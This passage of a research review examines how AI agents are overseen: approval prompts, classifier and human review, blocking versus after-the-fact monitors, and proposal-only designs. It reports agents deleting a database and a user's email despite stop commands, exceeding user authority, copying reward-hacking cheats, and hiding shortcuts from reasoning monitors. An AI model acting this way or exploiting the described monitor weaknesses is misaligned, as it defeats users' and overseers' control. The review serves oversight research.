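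Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Almost all of these users had rules broad enough to permit practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

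Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, during about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work, and on that basis it argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action. But a person who is watching can't stop an accident that happens as quickly as the PocketOS deletion did.

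*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever code is in that file.

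### Anthropic's replacement for the prompts

Anthropic responded by having a model do most of the approving. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Other actions, such as shell commands, go through a two-stage classifier. A fast filter first gives a one-word verdict, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reviews it again and reasons before deciding. The classifier sees the user's messages and what the agent is about to run, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to allow an action. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system involves the user again.

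The full classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, isn't permission to overwrite the project's history.

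Anthropic then compared auto mode with people. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands (14%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). People stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

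The testers had stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode's classifier let through. Having them check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

The experiment probably understates how well people catch mistakes at work. The testers were not using their own code and had nothing at stake, and Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead. The company's data from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each step.

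Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The 13.6% figure comes from people who were working through a stream of mostly routine commands, so that advice makes sense for someone who looks closely at a few important ones.

### When reviewers defer

Two controlled studies from 2026 show some conditions under which people go along with an agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or publicly announcing the user's trip, went beyond what the user had asked for.

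One group reviewed every action and approved 40% of those that overreached. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten for people to review, including all seven that overreached. The second group had fewer prompts, most of them about real problems, but still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. Reducing the number of prompts did not by itself make people more careful.

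A third group first wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them, and they approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. The higher approval rate could be partly due to selection, since anyone firmly opposed to a type of action could have set it to "never" and would not have been asked. But selection can't explain all of it. Even counting the actions that "never" rules blocked, this group stopped only 40% of all overreach, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything case by case. Writing the rules may have made people feel that the agent was already under control, but Yan did not test that.

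Approving an action in this study was not always a mistake. Some participants may have been glad to have the $12 travel insurance, and 88% of the first group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Readers may see these approvals as failures or as accepting useful help, depending on whether they object to an agent exceeding its instructions.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses cases with a clearer right answer. In one, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal. The reviewer can see the problem only if they know both what the user said at the start and where the file came from.

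The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
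| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Arranging the facts seems to have helped further, but with 20 people per screen the effect is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a range from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When the violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the arranged version or the log.

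These volunteers caught 45% of harmful requests even with the simplest screen, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks were different, but the volunteers also saw far more harmful requests. Half of all their requests were harmful, and a reviewer soon learns to expect harm at that rate. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, which is much closer to real work.

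*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors faster and were more confident in their answers, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

### 2,000 actions a day

Suppose the shop grows until its agents hold 2,000 actions a day for approval. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes 16.7 hours, slightly more than two people can do in eight-hour shifts without a break. If the number of actions grows and the shop doesn't add staff, reviewers have proportionally less time for each one.

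| Held actions a day | Time for each with the same staff | Hours needed at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30 seconds | 16.7 |
| 4,000 | 15 seconds | 33.3 |
| 8,000 | 7.5 seconds | 66.7 |
| 20,000 | 3 seconds | 166.7 |

With 4,000 actions to review, reviewers have less time for each one than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took with the barest screen. Those volunteers approved more than half of the harmful requests they saw on it. With 8,000 actions, reviewers have about eight seconds for each, similar to Yan's first group, which made 18 decisions in 142 seconds.

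The staff could instead read at a careful pace and leave some actions unread. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described spot-checking their agents' work rather than reviewing all of it, which suggests that people often do this.

Whether careful spot-checking catches more harmful actions than hurried review depends on how reviewers choose what to check. Suppose 40 of 4,000 actions a day are harmful, and the median times in the first and last rows of the Hossain table are averages. Quick reviews at 16.3 seconds each would cover 92% of the actions and catch 45% of the harmful ones among them, or about 17 of the 40. Careful reviews at 33.2 seconds each would catch 76% of the harmful actions they reached, but would cover only 45% of all actions, so they would catch about 14 if reviewers picked at random. Careful review would also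 leave more than 2,000 actions a day unread, and these would either run unreviewed or join a backlog.

### Fewer items, better prepared

Careful review is worthwhile once something better than chance selects the actions. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier flagged about 93% of overreaching actions and 8.5% of harmless ones. A filter that performed equally well on the shop's 4,000 actions would send reviewers about 374, including 37 of the 40 harmful ones. Reviewing those carefully would take under three and a half hours and catch about 28 harmful actions, compared with 17 when people hurry through all 4,000.

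That estimate is optimistic. It combines rates from different kinds of work and assumes that people stay as alert when one request in ten is harmful as when half are. Yan's second group gives reason to doubt this, because people still approved nearly half of the overreaching actions after a filter had removed many of the harmless ones. The estimate also doesn't show that the shop needs people for this step. The second stage of Anthropic's classifier did the same job without them, and the two stages together caught 83% of the overreaching actions in Anthropic's small sample, compared with 70% (28 out of 40) in the estimate.

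People may contribute more if they can change a proposal instead of only accepting or refusing it. Four of Magentic-UI's 12 participants asked for a third option besides yes and no. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser page for reviewing the work of agents that normally run in a text terminal. The page shows the whole plan as a series of cards, and the user can rewrite, reorder or delete steps before anything runs. Users can also edit an email paragraph by paragraph, and approve one part of a code change while sending back another.

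The evidence for AgentClick consists of three demonstrations. In one, a user reviewing a plan to train an image-recognition model added an instruction to save the model every ten rounds, and the agent complied. Zhuang and colleagues say the demonstrations are not a controlled user study, and they did not measure whether reviewers catch more mistakes.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which is some indirect evidence that they read plans more carefully. But many of those rejections may be matters of taste, since most participants who edited Magentic-UI's plans did so to suit their own preferences. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to it. Mozannar and colleagues often saw agents do more in a step than its description included, so something still has to check each action against the plan.

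In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) propose that people reviewing riskier changes to computer networks get a bundle instead of a chat transcript. One wrong network setting can cut off many users. The bundle contains the exact change, the conditions that must hold before it starts, the results of automatic checks, a plan for trying it on a small part of the network first, the signs that should trigger a rollback and how to carry one out, and links to the evidence. The shop's version might list the day's refunds, confirm that no order has already received one, and include a plan to pay ten before the rest. The rollback plan would be weak because the shop can't take a refund back on its own.

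Automatic checks take over work that people do badly. Network engineers often compare by hand the routes that traffic takes before and after a planned change, a task that *Relational Network Verification* (2024) calls "tedious, mind-numbing". The task gets harder as the list of differences grows, and a missing change is harder to spot than a wrong one. Hossain and colleagues have some evidence that software can do part of such checking for AI agents. An agent they ran on tasks that contained attacks carried out a forbidden action in 52 of 120 runs. When a program that tracked where each file came from could block actions, that number fell to 6, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100.

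Nobody has shown that the complete bundle works. Bilal and colleagues offer it as a design and caution that it doesn't guarantee good approvals. None of the 13 working agent systems they reviewed had tested the full sequence from proposal through independent checking and execution to rollback. Trying a change on a small scale first can limit the damage even when the reviewer has approved something harmful. The list of passed checks could make harm more likely, because a reviewer who sees that everything has passed has less reason to look further. Hossain and colleagues suggest measuring this by giving reviewers deliberately wrong summaries and counting how many they catch.

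## Is checking an agent's work afterwards as good as checking it live?

Checking an agent's work afterwards can be as good as live checking at finding mistakes, and sometimes better, but it usually comes too late to prevent them. When researchers had four AI models check the same failed runs both ways, one did clearly better with the whole record, and the other three showed no detectable difference. However, the experiment let the reviewers go back and correct the mistake before it happened, whereas a shop that finds a wrong refund in last night's log has already paid it.

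Most monitors that read an agent's every step are AI models, which can block actions before the agent takes them or review them afterwards.

| | Blocking monitor | After-the-fact monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it can read | The run so far and the next action | The whole run, including how it ended |
| When it reports | Before the action takes effect | Minutes to months afterwards |
| What it can still change | This action and later ones | Later actions, plus whatever someone can repair |
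| What a false alarm costs | Legitimate work stops | A reviewer's time |

### How early a failure shows

Live checking works only if signs of trouble appear before the harm is done. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors could identify failed agent runs from the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each recorded run, and from the whole run. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers set 0.70 as the threshold for a useful warning.

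On 376 runs of programming tasks, their own detector reached 0.74 after a quarter of the run. On 660 runs from tau-bench, which simulates customer service, no detector reached 0.70 at any point, even with the complete run, so waiting for the full record would not have helped. These detectors use the shape of a run, such as its length and which steps depend on which. A language model that reads the text might do better.

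The early success on programming tasks is also less useful than it looks. Failed runs tended to be short, and a model that used only run length scored 0.79 at the 25% mark. A live monitor can't use length in the same way, because the 25% mark can't be identified until the run ends.

A complete record doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis either. Zhao and colleagues asked eleven language models to name the decisive mistake in each of 126 failed runs. The best of them, GPT-5.5, agreed with the human label 45% of the time, compared with 12% for a random choice. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 agreed with it 45% to 50% of the time.

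Felicia and colleagues measured monitors' *early intervention rate*, the share of detected runs in which the first alert comes at the first harmful step or within the next three. A monitor with 847 fixed rules scored 23%, about the same as raising the alarm at a random step (24%). A small language model that read each proposed step before it ran scored 89% and detected 95% of the runs that went wrong. Its early intervention rate was 100% for destructive actions such as deleting a database, but only 72% when an agent gave itself extra permissions.

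Language models wrote all of these runs, based on real incidents, and the runs are tidier than real logs. The three-step allowance is also generous. The PocketOS database was deleted in nine seconds, and an alert even one step late would have been useless.

### ReplayRCA: the same failures checked both ways

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, compared checking an agent's work live with checking it afterwards, using the same failures. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, in which an agent looks up orders, pays refunds, cancels orders, writes to customers and corrects stock in three warehouses. In a typical task, a customer asks for compensation for late deliveries. The agent has to find the current policy among outdated ones, subtract earlier refunds, apply an annual cap and ignore a false claim in the customer's message. A program checks the result, and refunds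 must be correct to the cent.

The agents were small models. Canale and Soulis kept 62 failing runs and added 25 that reliably succeeded. In each of the failing runs, the agent had failed the task in at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely recovered when restarted.

The after-the-fact reviewer read a whole failed run, 66 steps on average, and knew that it had failed but not why. It had to name one step to change and a replacement action. The live supervisor watched all 87 runs without knowing which would fail. Before each irreversible action (a refund, a cancellation, an email, a stock correction or declaring the task finished), it could let the action go ahead or replace it, but could intervene only once per run.

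The scoring works the same way for both:

1. The software restores the simulated shop to its exact state before the chosen step.
2. It carries out the replacement action and lets the original agent continue alone, five times.
3. It restores the shop again, repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent continue five times. This is the placebo.
4. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo, in percentage points.

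The score is the success rate across five corrected runs minus the success rate across five placebo runs, which keep the agent's original action, in percentage points. In one late-delivery run, most models replaced an incomplete email at step 43. The agent then succeeded in all five runs, compared with one of five with its original email, for a score of +80. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The agent then failed in all five runs, compared with three successes in five with the original refund, for a score of −60.

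The placebo matters because agents often recover on a second try. Restarting from a random step with nothing changed led to success 27.7% of the time. Without the subtraction, a reviewer who didn't understand the failure at all would have received credit for those recoveries.

Four models took both roles on the 62 failing runs.

| Model | Score afterwards | Score live | Difference (95% interval) |
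|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 (−23 to −5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 (−14 to +6) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 (−10 to +7) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 (−8 to +14) |

Only OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol shows a significant gap between reviewing work afterwards and supervising it live. It was among the better reviewers but the weakest of the five live supervisors tested. Its timing may explain this. Sol tended to intervene early, and 81% of its live interventions made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent then still had to make the decision itself, and could get it wrong again. A less likely explanation is that the live supervisor could act only before irreversible steps, since 90% of the diagnoses Sol made as a reviewer named such a step.

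For the other three models, the intervals are wide enough to allow for a real difference of about ten points in either direction, so the results don't show that live and later checking are equally good. They also indicate that an operator can't pick a live supervisor by testing how well it explains old failures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, did significantly better than Sol as a live supervisor.

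False alarms varied more between models than the scores did. On the 25 runs that were going to succeed, Claude Haiku 5.5 intervened once, Gemini 3.8 Flash twice, Sol and DeepSeek three times each, and GPT-6 Luna eight times. These interventions did almost no harm because the agent usually finished the task anyway. False alarms would do more harm if the supervisor cancelled orders or froze accounts.

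The mix of runs also made the supervisors look better than they would if failures were rare, because 71% of the runs were heading for failure. If only one run in a hundred failed and Sol still intervened in 12% of the good ones, as it did in the test, it would interrupt about twelve good runs for every bad one. The 12% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 25 good runs.

### Real refunds stay paid

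The scores for later review depend on being able to undo the agent's actions. In the simulation, correcting step 40 erases the wrong refund made at that step and everything that followed. A real reviewer who later works out what the agent should have done can't go back to step 40, because the agent has already paid the refund and sent the email.

So Sol's +45.2 measures how well it understood a failure, while its +30.6 measures a gain a shop could get, as long as it pauses the agent before each irreversible action. For a wrong payment that the shop can't recover, even the weakest live supervisor does better than a later diagnosis, which prevents none of the loss in that run, however good it is.

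Reviewers who checked the work afterwards in the experiment also knew that the run had failed, which real reviewers often don't. A shop's monitor has to find the bad runs before it can explain them. The experiment's reviewers also had a perfect log, because the software had stored every action and its result and could reproduce them exactly.

The results for both roles have other limits. All the tasks come from one simulated business, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis also ran the Claude models below their highest reasoning setting. When they gave Claude Haiku 5.5 more room to reason, its score as a reviewer rose from +32.3 to +47.4, a change as large as the gap between Sol's scores in the two roles.

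### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that spread

Later review is much more useful when the same mistake would otherwise happen again. Suppose the refund agent that misread a rule pays its hundred wrong refunds a day one at a time, about 14 minutes apart. If a monitor finds the problem half an hour after the first refund and staff correct it at once, three wrong refunds go out and the other 97 are prevented. A blocking monitor would prevent only three more. A reviewer who reads the log at the end of the day can't prevent any of that day's wrong refunds, but can still prevent the next day's.

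This arithmetic assumes that mistakes arrive at a steady rate, but they may not when agents read each other's work, because one agent's bad behaviour can lead to more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct solution would fail. The instructions told agents not to write code to fool the test, and to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

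Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always did honest work, and the other 191 were free to choose. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted". Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

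When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% in the last round, three rounds later. That is an increase from about 21 agents in each network to 57. A monitor that reported after the last round would find nearly three times as many cheating agents as one that reported after the first, and the additional agents would all have started cheating while it waited.

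Catching a cheat afterwards didn't stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. In another, 96% of agents copied a cheat that had been accepted. When a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it.

Warnings worked much better if the system had not yet approved the cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the shared record carried no label, compared with 82% if the record marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid varied the label, not the timing, but in practice a slow reviewer is more likely to find that an automatic check has already accepted the work. A blocking monitor might avoid this by keeping the cheat out of the shared record. Nobody tested that, and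 Vaid lists removing rejected cheats as a question for future research.

The effect varies by model and may not last. One OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounts for about four-fifths of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, they all followed the rule. Every task was also a programming problem with a test that no honest solution could pass, which is an unusually strong temptation to cheat. Still, these experiments give operators whose agents share a codebase or memory a reason to check work before other agents can read it.

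### When the record leaves things out

An after-the-fact monitor can find only what the record contains. Some of the record comes from the surrounding system, such as a payment provider's list of transfers. The rest comes from the agent, including its written reasoning and its summary of what it did. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more cheating than reading only its actions and outputs.

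Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative without improving its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any model Google released, in which the training process also judged the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

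Over the same run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning would have reported an improvement. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, shortcuts that the model didn't mention became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not judged, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which supports Google's view that judging the reasoning caused the change.

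Anthropic, like Google, has put such pressure on a model. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic did so by accident in around 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). The figure doesn't measure how much this changed what the model writes. The UK's AI Security Institute concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on its own tests of unreleased models, that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

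Live monitors that rely on the agent's reasoning can also miss shortcuts the agent doesn't mention. But a blocking monitor always sees the proposed action, because the action can't run until the monitor allows it. A later reviewer has the same evidence only if something other than the agent logged the action in full. For the refund agent, the reviewer would need to compare its nightly summary with the payment provider's records. If the summary lists 40 refunds and the provider sent 43, the comparison reveals a problem that the summary alone would not.

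### What slow monitors do well

Live checking costs more because the monitor has to make a judgment before every risky action instead of once per run. In the back-office experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about 8,600 tokens per run as a live supervisor and 3,500 as a later reviewer. The figures were about 19,200 and 4,100 for Claude Haiku 5.5, and 59,200 and 42,400 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These totals exclude the tokens the monitor reads. Including them would widen the gap, since a live supervisor has to read the run so far before each decision. An after-the-fact monitor can also save money by reading only a sample of runs.

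A slow monitor can also compare runs, as a person reviewing a whole batch can, and it can do so over months. A blocking monitor could also look up a customer's history, but the agent would have to wait for every lookup.

The best argument for checking afterwards is that false alarms don't block legitimate work. The language-model monitor that Felicia and colleagues tested flagged 5.6% of harmless runs. In their larger collection, where 8.1% of runs went wrong, they calculate that 60% of its alerts would be genuine. If only one run in a hundred went wrong, the same error rates would make about 15% of alerts genuine. Out of 10,000 runs, the monitor would flag 95 of the 100 bad ones and 554 harmless ones.

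With nearly six false alarms for each real one, blocking on such an alert is worthwhile if stopping a bad run prevents more than about six times the harm that interrupting a good run causes. Deleting a customer database is easily harmful enough to justify blocking. A wrong refund of $5 probably isn't if each false alarm leaves a customer waiting until Monday, and the shop would do better to log the alert and read it later.

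An operator can therefore use both, with a blocking monitor on the few actions that are damaging and hard to undo and an after-the-fact monitor on everything. Developers already monitor their own agents after the fact. Anthropic (2025) listed automatic offline monitoring of internal Claude Code use among the safeguards in a pilot risk report. OpenAI says it monitors complete runs of its GPT-6 Astra model, including the reasoning, and requires a model to pass an alignment test before staff may use it. The monitoring can find problems that the test missed, but only after staff have started using the model.

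### The Tumbler Ridge account

A later review can also find a problem in time but prevent nothing because no one acts on it. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's misuse detection systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The case involved a person talking to a chatbot, not an agent taking actions, but as with any other after-the-fact monitor, software raised an alert and people decided what to do about it.

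OpenAI banned the account. Its staff considered referring it to the police but decided not to, as the company confirmed in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, OpenAI judged that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

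OpenAI banned the attacker's account more than seven months before the attack, so detection was not too slow. The company controlled only access to its own product, and even there the ban's effect is doubtful because the attacker had a second account. The danger was outside ChatGPT, where only someone outside the company could have stepped in. Nobody can know whether referring the case to the police would have prevented the killings. The police might have found too little to act on, or they might have acted and still failed to stop an attack months later.

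OpenAI has since changed its policy. In *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*, a company representative said that OpenAI would refer the account to the police if it discovered the account today. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police, and that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

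A faster monitor would have made no difference here, but a lower threshold for referral might have. With a lower threshold, though, the police would also receive more reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone, based on conversations those people thought were private.

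## What makes a review-only limit hold?

A review-only limit holds best when the agent has no means of acting, and worst when only an instruction stops it. In an October 2026 test, agents that were technically able to take actions their users hadn't authorised did so in 19.2% of runs. Software that blocks actions is a stronger barrier than an instruction, but it works only for the actions it covers, and people can accidentally loosen it later.

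### Instruction, permission and design

Suppose the shop wants its agent to recommend refunds and leave the payments to staff. The simplest way is to instruct the agent to do this. The agent can still issue refunds itself, so the limit depends on the model having the instruction in its context and following it every time.

The shop could instead give the agent a login that lets it read orders but not send money. If the agent tries to pay anyway, by mistake or because a customer's message has tricked it, the payment provider refuses. This fails if the login allows more than the shop realises, or if the agent finds another login. The agent may also be able to change the setting, as when Magentic-UI's agent approved its own actions after the researchers had switched off its protections.

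A third way is to give the model no logins or tools, so that it can only send proposals to a second program. If that program does nothing except show the proposals to staff, no error by the model can move money. The shop then has to trust the second program, which is easier to check than a language model because it is ordinary code.

One advantage of instructions is that they can express distinctions that no payment provider has a setting for, such as not offering a refund to someone who only asked where their parcel was. An operator will therefore nearly always need some instructions. The worrying ones are those the agent could cause serious harm by breaking. PocketOS's agent had such an instruction, the rule against destructive actions, before it deleted the company's database.

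### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to her posts, which Willison quotes, she asked the agent to list what it would archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting mail without asking.

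Yue's screenshots show that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. A comment in another command described looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

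Yue said this happened because the real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation outgrows that limit, the agent's software replaces the earlier parts with a summary. The summary apparently left out her instruction to wait.

Yue wasn't sure of her compaction theory. Another user suggested that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she replied that she had deleted all of those she could find but might have missed something. The blog post *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that when she later asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, it answered "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This is weak evidence against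 the compaction theory, because her question had just restated the rule and models' accounts of their own past behaviour are unreliable.

Read-only access to the mailbox would have prevented the deletions, whether the agent had forgotten the instruction, ignored it or given more weight to another one.

Yue's attempts to stop the agent failed for a similar reason. Her messages reached the model as more text, through the same channel as the original instruction, and the agent kept going. She had to go to the machine and stop the program itself. In the prevention formula, T was short because she noticed the problem within minutes, and c was high because she recognised it at once. But the response took too long because she had no working way to halt the agent remotely.

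### One run in five

Yue's case is a single accident, but *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstep when only an instruction limits them. Its test, AuthorizationBench, is based on 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user asked for. The researchers turned each case into a task, then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent to produce 286 tasks in all.

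Each task has an "authorization contract" with three parts: the user's instruction, what counts as finishing the job, and one or more specific actions outside the agent's authority. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but along the way it uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The user had authorised it only to read the forum. A run counts as exceeding authority if the agent takes any of the listed actions, even if no harm follows.

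The test environment deliberately left the forbidden actions possible. An agent might be able to delete files without being allowed to, but it could always finish its task without breaking the rules. The results therefore show how well an instruction works when no permission settings enforce it.

The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three *harnesses* (the software that lets a model work as an agent), for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. The best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness, exceeded its authority in 10.5% of runs. The worst, GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness, did so in 26.6%.

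| Condition | Runs that exceeded the user's authority |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Overstepping would cause direct harm | 17.9% |
| Overstepping would cause no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Malicious text encouraged the agent to overstep | 17.6% |
| Ordinary circumstances encouraged it | 23.5% |
| The agent asked the user something before finishing | 14.0% |
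| The agent didn't ask | 21.6% |

More reasoning made no difference overall, and neither did skill at the task. GLM 5.3 finished about 95% of its tasks and still had the worst results. The gap between harmful and harmless overstepping could be chance. The agents also went wrong more often under ordinary pressure than under malicious pressure, which probably isn't chance and matters for anyone who thinks of limits mainly as a defence against attackers.

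Asking the user was the only behaviour in the study clearly associated with a lower rate of overstepping. After adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overstepping were 40% lower in runs where the agent asked. But agents were not randomly assigned to ask, so they may have asked in situations where they would have been careful anyway. The simulated user also always answered, and followed a script that refused every proposal to overstep. Asking the people in Yan's study, who approved 40% or more of such proposals, would have done less to prevent overstepping.

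The researchers built the tasks around situations known to lead agents to overstep, so the 19.2% isn't the rate for everyday use. Other features of the study push the figure down. The researchers counted only actions listed in advance, so an agent that overstepped in an unexpected way passed. Each run was also limited to five minutes, so the study provides little evidence about long jobs like Yue's, in which an instruction can drop out of a summary.

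Some of the agents overstepped only by reading. In one task, a user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside the workspace and opened a private finance file. A read-only login would not have stopped this, so a review-only limit must also restrict what the agent may read.

### A model that can only propose

Fokou built a working version of PARALLAX, the design that separates the reasoning model from the program that executes actions. The model's process can't open files, run commands or use the network, apart from its connections to the model provider and to the executing program. When the model wants something done, it sends a proposal, which goes through up to four checks:

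1. Fixed rules allow the action, deny it or pass it on, in under a millisecond. Reading a file in the workspace goes through, for example, while reading the user's stored access keys does not.
2. A list of 37 known danger patterns and a small trained classifier both examine the action, and either can block it. This takes about two seconds.
3. A second language model judges actions that the rules reserve for it or that the classifier finds doubtful. It sees the proposed action but not the conversation, so that text which has misled the first model is less likely to mislead it too.
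4. A person decides whatever remains. If nobody answers within five minutes, the system refuses the action.

An error in any check also blocks the action. Before the program deletes or overwrites a file, it saves a copy that the user can restore.

PARALLAX runs proposals that pass its checks, so it is not review-only by default. But an operator could reliably make the whole system review-only by adding a rule that denies every action that changes something, because the model would have no way to edit that rule.

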